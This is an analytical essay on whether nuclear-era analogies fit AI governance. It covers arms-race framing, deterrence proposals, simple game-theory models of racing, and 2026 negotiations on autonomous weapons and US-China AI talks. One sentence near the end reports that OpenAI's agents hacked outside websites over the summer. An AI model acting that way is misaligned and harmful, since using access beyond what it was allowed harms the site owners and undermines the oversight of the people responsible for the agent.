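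The signatories compared priorities and said nothing about whether AI resembles a warhead. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign. The sentence they signed contains no probability, mechanism, date or remedy, which probably helped to attract signatures. But readers who want to know what such a danger would look like, or what to do about it, have to fill in the rest, and they can readily borrow from nuclear war the idea of a sudden catastrophe, a handful of states able to cause it, and an agency with inspectors. OpenAI's leaders explicitly borrowed the idea of an agency in 2023, when they proposed an international body for superintelligence similar to the IAEA.

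### What carries over from nuclear history

Hatz, drawing on work by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, recounts that between 1944 and 1951 the atomic bomb led senior officials to take seriously ideas that would normally have sounded naive. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy, and influential Americans considered giving up their country's atomic monopoly. People who want similarly ambitious controls on AI cite this as proof that a new technology can briefly widen the range of possible policies.

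Hiroshima, however, gave every government the same evidence of the bomb's dangers on the same day. Several scholars in Hatz's review point out that AI has produced no comparable agreement about its dangers. The comparison to the bomb as a strategic shock therefore holds only if one expects AI to cause such a shock, and it is uncomfortable to plan around a policy that would become possible only after a disaster.

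The Baruch Plan's failure may be more useful for thinking about AI agreements than the excitement that preceded it. Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, infer that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. If they are right, a government that plans to win the AI race before negotiating has the order wrong. But they draw this inference from very few cases, and the Baruch Plan also suffered from secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics.

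The second similarity is shared danger. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits while remaining enemies because neither could win a nuclear war. McNamara thinks great powers could reason the same way about unsafe AI, and he suggests using a Cold War method called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One side makes a small concession, announces it, and waits for the other to match it before going further. This requires little trust at the start, but both sides must believe they face a common danger, and McNamara acknowledges that some experts see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence.

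Scientists also played a part in nuclear restraint that AI researchers might repeat. Before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. Katja Grace, who studied his efforts, concluded that their success was limited or ambiguous. Networks of experts later helped design the safeguards against nuclear proliferation, and McNamara hopes that AI experts will do the same. He also notes that AI experts have closer commercial ties than the scientists on government nuclear programmes had.

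Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite the security at Los Alamos. For this reason, the philosopher Toby Ord rejects the idea of leaving most AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. If ideas leak from a leading AI laboratory as they did in the 1940s, competitors will be close behind, and the laboratory will have little of the head start it might have counted on to make its system safe.

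### What does not carry over

AI has many uses, whereas nuclear weapons have one. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) add three differences from an article by Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, while governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital, while nuclear weapons need large physical facilities. AI can also change substantially in the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

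The second difference causes the most trouble for inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Experts solved the problem with a detector that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. The same model can summarise a budget and rank targets, and methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet give answers that experts would generally accept.

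Some researchers therefore want to inspect the hardware. Advanced chips are physical objects made by a small number of firms, and training a leading model takes a great many of them, so chips could play the role that uranium plays in nuclear inspections. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, argues that this could make AI agreements about as verifiable as successful nuclear agreements. Even so, hidden chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. A finished model also consists of numbers, called weights, which a thief can easily copy, unlike a stolen warhead.

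These difficulties explain why most researchers who examine an "IAEA for AI" heavily qualify the idea. Many prefer to combine functions from several bodies, including the agencies that oversee civil aviation and climate science. The original IAEA also had trouble enforcing its rules, so a perfect copy would have its weaknesses too.

Other proposals copy nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could strike first without suffering devastating retaliation. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted the idea as "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state considering an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example by attacking its data centres, and so would hold back.

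The names are alike, but the timing is different. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can recognise, whereas sabotage would have to come before the rival's AI was finished. Someone would therefore have to decide whether a training run was a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial upgrade. A mistake could start the conflict that the arrangement is supposed to prevent. Its defenders can answer that states may sabotage one another's projects anyway, and that it is better to discuss the rules in advance.

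Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite the differences. In her view, researchers can use nuclear history to find concepts that describe rivalry precisely, to see which policies are likely to fail, and to make bold proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to be much like a bomb. Her sample favours this conclusion, because she selected works that explicitly drew insights from the nuclear domain, and scholars who found no insights there would rarely have written such a work. Still, the first two uses seem sound. For example, knowing why inspectors could count missiles helps explain why they cannot count software the same way.

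### Does the comparison encourage all-or-nothing thinking?

One of the sharper objections to the extinction statement, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is that comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack revives the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous episodes of the nuclear arms race. In the late 1950s, for example, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles. Because they thought that falling behind could mean annihilation, they saw the supposed gap as a reason to build many more missiles.

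On this view, nuclear winter would be a better comparison. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting, and the harm would spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. AI might do damage in a similar way, through disinformation, polarisation and a general loss of trust in what people see and hear. If most of the danger looks like this, measures that reduce it by a fifth or a third are worth having, though they seem pointless to someone who thinks the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction.

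The alternative comparison is also biased, because it suits slow social harms much better than the weapons risks that arms control deals with. A pathogen release or a mistaken missile launch is a discrete event that somebody either prevents or doesn't. A person who believes that AI could cause extinction will also not accept that this belief is a habit of thought left over from the 1950s. They may be wrong about the probability, but they too can support partial measures, since cutting a 2% chance of extinction to 1% would be an enormous gain.

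Matthijs Maas, whom both Hatz and McNamara cite, draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear era. He argues against two common beliefs: that AI arms races are inevitable, and that states will ignore calls for governance that conflict with their interests. Governments were able to slow, redirect or sometimes avert the spread of nuclear weapons, with help from small groups of experts. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

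This is a good answer to the claim that restraint never works. But restraint came slowly, since the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads before they reduced their numbers, and it is unclear how much treaties contributed compared with cost, alliances and luck. The nuclear age is also a single case, which can be studied only by people who survived it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. It finds that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States want limits on weapons that seem horrible and have little military value. Limits work best when they are simple, when compliance is practical and visible, and when few countries need to agree. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held so far. Limits on submarine warfare and on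 bombing cities collapsed, partly because commanders found them impossible to follow in war.

By these criteria, AI as a whole is a very poor candidate for arms control, since it is useful, widespread and hard to define. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but limits on particular uses may be possible. A restriction on AI in nuclear command would be one such limit. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a group of scholars goes further, judging traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and proposing new models such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. The nuclear comparison can obscure this choice between limiting a use and limiting a technology, because for warheads the two are nearly the same.

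### When is a competition an arms race?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to treat talk of an AI race as a hazard separate from an actual race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and either could make conflict more likely. The authors look for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI that would encourage cooperation. They write that the talk also reflects real changes, as companies compete for a small pool of talented researchers and China announces ambitions for global leadership.

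Whether AI competition counts as an "arms race" depends partly on the definition. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth is 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 20% or 25%. Britain and Germany met this standard with their navies before the First World War. AI competition was not an arms race by this standard. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, or about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion.

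The Pentagon's requests for AI funding have since grown, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. These figures evidently use a narrower definition of AI than the $5 billion estimate. The requests grew by about 31% a year, well above Wallace's threshold. But Wallace was measuring whole military budgets, and an extra $1 billion hardly changes a total of $700 billion.

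The test may also be getting less useful. Militaries had to pay for their own battleships, but they can rent AI that private investors have paid for. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, plans in its AI strategy of 9 January to draw on "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private investment (US Department of War, 2026). Military capability could therefore grow quickly while military spending on AI stayed small.

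Scharre's other objection, that AI is a general-purpose technology and most private investment in it goes into products other than weapons, is stronger. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, makes the same point about the leading AI companies, which pursue profit and do not build weapons themselves. But commercial and military AI are not fully separate. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have partnered with prominent AI companies to put the companies' most advanced models to military use.

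Scharre rejects the label but insists that the competition is still dangerous. He prefers to call it a "security dilemma", a situation in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe. Suppose one army automates its defences so that they react faster than a person could. Its rival may then have to automate too, even if human judgement would have produced better decisions. Neither gains an advantage, and both have less control over how a war starts and stops. Stock exchanges had a similar problem with high-speed trading, but regulators could impose automatic pauses when prices moved too quickly, and nobody has that power over two armies.

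### Is the rivalry real whatever people call it?

*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes AI competition as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. On this view, these two countries compete for the best models, the most computing power and the most talented people, while other countries choose whom to depend on. Anyone who agrees will see little practical value in arguing over the term "arms race".

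This would be true only if a lead lasted, and Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that it would. AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. Knowledge also spreads, so the leader's progress may help its rivals advance. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but releasing it in September 2024 showed everyone that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

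Arbel and Tokson give the best counterexamples to their own case. For decades, a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. The two law professors think that AI spreads more easily, through papers, poached staff and access to the models. They also consider whether AI will improve itself so quickly that nobody can catch up, but they expect hardware and electricity to slow it down. This last judgement is the least secure, and it matters a great deal because the race would have something like a finish line if self-improvement compounded.

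The evidence that China is racing to build AGI is mixed, and weaker than American speeches suggest. Transformer notes that the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, and Chinese planners compare the technology to electricity and the steam engine. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Omissions from public documents are poor evidence about secret intentions. The absence of a single state project pooling the country's computing power is stronger evidence, because a serious government attempt at AGI would probably need one and it would be hard to hide. Several Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors.

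American companies had reasons to promote the story of a race anyway. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In January 2025, Wang, who co-wrote the deterrence proposal and was then chief executive of Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War". His company sold AI services to the Pentagon. As with warnings of catastrophe, a company's commercial interest in a claim does not show that the claim is false.

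Even people who agree that there is a race disagree about how to win it. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips because it feared that whoever reached AGI first would dominate for good. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that China should run its systems on American chips, because he thought winning meant getting the world to depend on American technology. Calling AI development a race makes it seem urgent, but the policies officials choose depend on what they think winning means.

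### Race talk and safety thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West make the most detailed case that talk of an AI race weakens safety. They are researchers at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) starts from the risk threshold, which in safety engineering is the level of danger above which someone has to act and below which society may accept the risk. Engineers cannot show that a system is safe enough until somebody has set that threshold.

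Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project, helped work out how to set risk thresholds for nuclear power during the Cold War. He suggested that the risk from a nuclear plant should never exceed that of everyday dangers people already accept, about 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim for a far lower figure. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure the risk, while elected representatives and regulators, who answer to the public, should decide how much of it to accept.

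Khlaaf and Myers West find it odd that people who compare AI's dangers to nuclear ones do not ask for nuclear standards. They argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have used a supposed race with China and speculation about extinction to set their own thresholds and speed up military adoption. Starr, who had helped build the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, worked during an actual arms race but did not conclude that competition justified looser limits.

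Part of this charge is too broad, because many people who fear extinction want AI development to slow down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has proposed a moratorium. The charge fits better when someone with this fear also sees AI development as a race and concludes that the responsible side must hurry.

The US government has since made the trade-off explicitly. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote in the January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. He argues that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future", so "speed wins". Air University's *War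 Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he said the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks".

This is strong evidence that arms-race reasoning can change official priorities. It does not show how much extra risk the department has accepted, because Hegseth neither defines "imperfect alignment" nor gives a number. It also complicates the claim that technologists have taken over such decisions, since a cabinet secretary who answers to an elected president made this one. He also has an argument, because soldiers can die when a defence against drones arrives a year late, and a sensible threshold has to count those deaths too. Starr's method allows for benefits as well as risks, but someone has to estimate both.

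Scharre uses the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, to show that armed forces may take shortcuts on testing, and press on despite accidents, to get a technology they value. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state but, under pressure to keep to the schedule, carried out only 33. In April 2000, an Osprey crashed because of that condition, killing 19 service members. Schedule pressure led to these shortcuts without any arms race in tiltrotor aircraft. Race talk is therefore only one of several pressures on testing, though it could well make the others harder to resist.

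Nuclear history may help most with regulation. The studies of domestic safety rules in Hatz's review reach fairly optimistic conclusions. One proposes requiring AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below agreed limits, as nuclear regulators require of power stations. Governments could impose this requirement without deciding whether AI is like a bomb.

### Two states, two choices

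A small model with invented numbers shows how talk of a race could affect behaviour and why fear of AI might not be enough to stop one. Two states each choose caution or speed. If both are cautious, each gets 4 points. If one is fast while the other is cautious, the fast one gets 3 and the cautious one gets 0. If both are fast, each gets 2.

Let p be the probability that one state assigns to the other being cautious. The expected value of caution is 4p, and that of speed is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so caution is at least as good as speed when p is at least 2/3. A state that puts p at 80% expects 3.2 from caution and 2.8 from speed, so it holds back. If its leaders then hear so many speeches about the rival's race for dominance that they lower p to 50%, caution falls to 2 and speed to 2.5, and the state races even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed.

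Arbel and Tokson describe this kind of effect when they call the AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Each side's investment then gives the other more evidence that the race is real. There is little direct evidence for the effect, but some comes from China. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained about the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. The participant said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

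The result also depends on the payoff for being the only fast state. If that payoff is 5 instead of 3, going fast is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from going slow, whatever the value of p. Both states then race even if each trusts the other to go slow. They get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they could have had by going slow. People who say that AI is first-past-the-post are in effect saying that the payoff is 5, and people who say that leads erode are in effect saying that it is closer to 3.

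A danger to both states doesn't necessarily make them more willing to hold back. Suppose that racing can now cause an accident that harms both states, whichever one caused it. If both race, each gets −2. If only one does, the cautious state gets −4, and the accident risk brings the fast state's payoff back down from 5 to 3. If p is the probability that the other state is cautious, the expected payoff is 8p − 4 for caution and 5p − 2 for speed. Caution is therefore at least as good as speed only if p is at least 2/3, the same threshold as in the first version. The outcomes are far more frightening than before, but the states need just as much trust. If the other side races, the accident can happen anyway, so a state that holds back gives up its share of the prize without removing the danger.

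The result depends on who suffers and on whether a second racer adds to the danger. The last two rows of the table vary these assumptions.

| Assumption | Both cautious | Fast alone | Cautious alone | Both fast | Caution pays if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prize for speed alone | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | at least 2/3 |
| Large prize for speed alone | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | never enough |
| Shared danger, fast state partly shielded | 4 | 3 | −4 | −2 | at least 2/3 |
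| Large prize, any racing costs each state 4 | 4 | 1 | −4 | −2 | at least 2/5 |
| Large prize, each racer costs both states 3 | 4 | 2 | −3 | −4 | anything |

In the fourth row, a state that races alone suffers as much from the danger as everyone else, and the threshold drops to 2/5. Fear encourages restraint here, but a state that thinks its rival will probably race still races. In the fifth row, every racer adds a danger of its own, so holding back makes a state safer even if its rival races, and restraint is always the better choice.

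Which row applies depends on what people fear. People who fear accidents with badly tested weapons have reason to choose the last row, since each careless army adds its own accidents. But those who fear a single uncontrollable superintelligence, built by whoever gets there first, may think one country's restraint would achieve very little. This could explain why some of the people most frightened of AI want to stop it, while others want their own side to build it first.

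Where the threshold is high but not out of reach, a state needs evidence that its rival will be cautious. Speeches about danger are poor evidence because a racing state could make them just as easily. Scharre recommends signals that are hard to fake, such as spending on safety research and on facilities for testing military AI, and some openness about how the tests work. Washington and Beijing could exchange such information in talks. But as Scharre and Lamberth point out, openness that reassures a rival can also reveal where a state's own forces are weak, and a government that expects a war will be the least willing to take that risk.

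## How have these framings shaped negotiations on military AI?

Diplomats have discussed military AI for more than a decade, and outsiders have often told them that it will transform war. Judging whether such descriptions mattered requires comparing them with what governments then agreed, and asking whether military interest, rivalry or the difficulty of checking compliance would have led to the same text anyway. Often they would have, because the states that expect the most from these weapons can usually block or ignore an agreement they dislike.

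### The campaign to ban autonomous weapons

Once a person has switched on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Its sensors detect objects that match a stored description, so the person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that not all military drones are autonomous in this sense, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. Some warships, for example, have had guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically since about 1980. Governments can therefore regulate autonomous weapons without deciding whether AI is transformative.

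The best-known argument for banning autonomous weapons is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2015. Thousands of AI researchers signed it, along with public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The signatories repeated a description of autonomous weapons as "the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms", and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Their main worry was price. Because autonomous weapons don't need rare materials as nuclear weapons do, they expected that once a major power built them, others would copy them cheaply and sell them to terrorists and dictators.

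The letter's signatories also thought that AI could benefit humanity greatly, and feared that its use in weapons would turn the public against the whole field. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. Pairing promise with danger usually favours supervised development, but here it favoured prohibition because the promise belonged to civilian AI and the danger to a class of weapons. A government could in principle give up the weapons and keep civilian AI, though the two cannot be separated as neatly in a general-purpose model.

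The negotiating process began before the letter. The campaign Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and that year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They set up a formal group of governmental experts at the end of 2016, about 17 months after the letter. The letter drew a great deal of press coverage and may have helped bring this about, but the only evidence for that is the order of events.

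Comparing these weapons to gunpowder and the atomic bomb could also have made a ban harder to get, because a general who believes the comparison has a reason to want the weapons. Baldus and Ferl similarly found that fear of a weapon often comes with the claim that states cannot do without it. But military interest came before the letter. A 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and did not prohibit autonomous weapons.

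Some governments responded to warnings of danger by emphasising benefits. In 2018, the United States submitted a paper to the CCW on the humanitarian benefits it expected from autonomy, such as fewer civilian casualties. The following year, the parties adopted 11 guiding principles, including one that measures should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies or access to them. The parties also warned against anthropomorphising the weapons, a mild criticism of people who talked about killer robots as if they had intentions.

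The clause on peaceful uses is weak evidence that hopes for AI's benefits shaped the negotiations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons also protect peaceful uses, so diplomats may have included the clause because such texts usually have one.

The campaigners have also narrowed their demands. In 2013, they wanted a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. A News reports that Stop Killer Robots now wants to ban only those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. This resembles the broader move from prohibition to risk management. It also has a practical explanation, since a complete ban would raise awkward questions about those guns on warships, while a narrower one is easier to define and attracts more governments.

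### What the Review Conference decided in November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. The expert group had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the conference to open treaty negotiations, which they wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying Guardian reporting.

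The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The group must work by consensus. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters, so the participants settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The English wording quoted by the Guardian uses "elaborate".

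Reactions to the conference's result differed sharply. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The attempt to start treaty negotiations collapsed, but the talks continued. The experts had been working only on elements of an instrument since 2023, and they now have to produce the instrument itself. That is a small but real step, since the instrument could still be non-binding.

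Most delegations evidently found the case for binding rules convincing. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries were in favour. The CCW has 128 parties, so the supporters would have comfortably won a vote requiring a two-thirds majority (86). But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal.

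Under the consensus rule, a campaign can persuade nearly every state and still fail. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that each of the 128 states independently has a 95% chance of accepting a text. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.95^128, or about 0.1%. If a campaign raises each state's chance to 99%, the chance of consensus is still only about 28%. Real states are not independent, since they bargain and follow their allies, which can make consensus easier.

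Russia blocked the talks most visibly. Its procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), which also lists the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding commitments. Because one objection is enough, a state that dislikes a proposal can keep fairly quiet while another stops it, so the result does not show whether the United States would have blocked the treaty alone.

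Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law already applies to autonomous weapons, and it requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. The ICRC replies that these rules are hard to obey with a weapon whose effects are hard to predict or limit. They disagree about whether new law is needed, and a state could take either side whether or not it thinks AI will transform war.

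Military interest explains much of the outcome, but not every state's position. Ukraine depends heavily on drones against Russia. Yet *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, lists it among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol. Ukraine may have expected the protocol not to restrict its own weapons, or it may have valued its standing with its European partners.

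The difficulty of verification only partly explains why governments have not agreed to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Inspectors would struggle to detect a software update that removed the human from a weapon's decisions, because the weapon would look the same. But in 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which autonomous weapons are also discussed, banned blinding lasers before armies had used them, without providing for inspections. Although blinding lasers were a narrow category with little military value, the ban shows that governments sometimes accept a rule they cannot check if they want it badly enough.

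### The same question under majority voting

In the UN General Assembly, a majority can adopt a resolution that no single state can veto. Its votes on autonomous weapons therefore give a better picture of how many governments share the concern:

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
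| November 2025, First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because the First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes before the full Assembly does. In October 2026, the committee approved another resolution, which the ICRC described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions are not binding, so they are easy to support, and some governments that like the idea of a treaty may be less willing to accept its obligations.

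The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one, after Trump had returned to office. Campaigners had not changed how they described the weapons, so the change of government is a more likely explanation than framing. It also fits the administration's general hostility to international AI regulation.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments tired of its consensus rule did this for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s, and concluded treaties within a few years. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could be strict, but at first it would mostly bind states that are not leading the development of these weapons. Defenders of the CCW consider this a poor trade-off. Those who favor going outside it answer that a treaty can make a weapon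 disreputable even among countries that never sign.

### Summits on responsible use

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits have covered everything armies do with AI, including logistics and intelligence analysis, rather than focusing on whether certain weapons should exist. They have treated military AI as a source of both opportunities and risks. This lets governments discuss it without promising to give anything up.

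About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

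The declaration from A Coruña sets out 20 principles. Its signatories affirm that humans are responsible for AI-enabled weapons, and they encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and training for the soldiers who use the systems. They also encourage governments to share information about national oversight where this is consistent with national security, which each government judges for itself.

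Support for the summits' texts fell by almost half between Seoul and A Coruña, although the texts were still voluntary and the organisers were still talking about responsible use. Mild language may help to persuade governments to take part, but it did not secure the support of the two most important ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries don't. Such rivalry does not fully explain the missing signatures, since a non-binding text about testing would hardly have restricted the Pentagon. Washington's general dislike of multilateral AI agreements probably mattered too.

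The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy belongs to the same approach. The Biden administration announced it at the summit in The Hague and published a revised version in November 2023, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. Endorsing states pledge to review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, train personnel, test systems throughout their service life and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, but they do not pledge to give up any weapon.

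Governments may have had reasons other than the language of opportunity and responsibility for choosing good practice over prohibition. The Pentagon had updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a few weeks before the declaration, and many of the declaration's measures match what that directive and other American policies already required. The United States was asking others to do what it was already doing, which would have suited it however the declaration was worded. For its allies, endorsing the declaration was an easy way to please Washington.

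Such texts can still help a defence ministry that has never tested its AI systems properly, by giving it a list of things to do and an international commitment its officials can cite when they ask for money. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to compare testing in states that endorsed the declaration with testing in similar states that did not.

The Netherlands and South Korea also brought their approach to the General Assembly, which adopted their resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The resolution on autonomous weapons that month received 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The military AI resolution was broader and milder, and it received fewer abstentions but also fewer votes in favor. In the Assembly, then, a resolution could win a large majority without talk of opportunities.

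### The Security Council and the White House

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, they warned that AI could endanger everyone. The Council had held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, but the invitation to Altman and Amodei shows how much standing AI developers have gained in explaining AI's dangers.

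A briefing to the Security Council does not bind any state. The Council can adopt binding resolutions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, however inspiring the briefing. Two of those members, the United States and Russia, opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva two months after the briefing.

Six days after the briefing, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers how the companies govern themselves and requires nothing of an army that buys their models.

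The accord fits the promise-and-danger framing well, since it treats AI as dangerous enough to need auditors and promising enough to keep developing. But a president who opposes regulation and companies that prefer to supervise themselves had strong reasons of their own to sign such an accord. Both also faced public pressure after OpenAI's agents hacked outside websites over the summer. It is unclear from the timing which of these mattered most, but the briefing in New York is among the less likely explanations.

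### Washington and Beijing choose their words

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, the Taiwanese outlet UDN reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither man is an arms control official. During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

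ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ mainly in their terms for the technology. The table also includes what each side said about human control after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
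| Purpose | views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Human control | humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | "ensure that AI remains under human control" |

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an explainer by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. Beijing has gone only as far as respecting the American choice of words. The difference is harmless for a hotline, which officials can use whatever the technology is called, but it could matter in a treaty. A government accused of breaking a rule on superintelligence could answer that its system was not superintelligent, and experts would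 disagree about whether it was.

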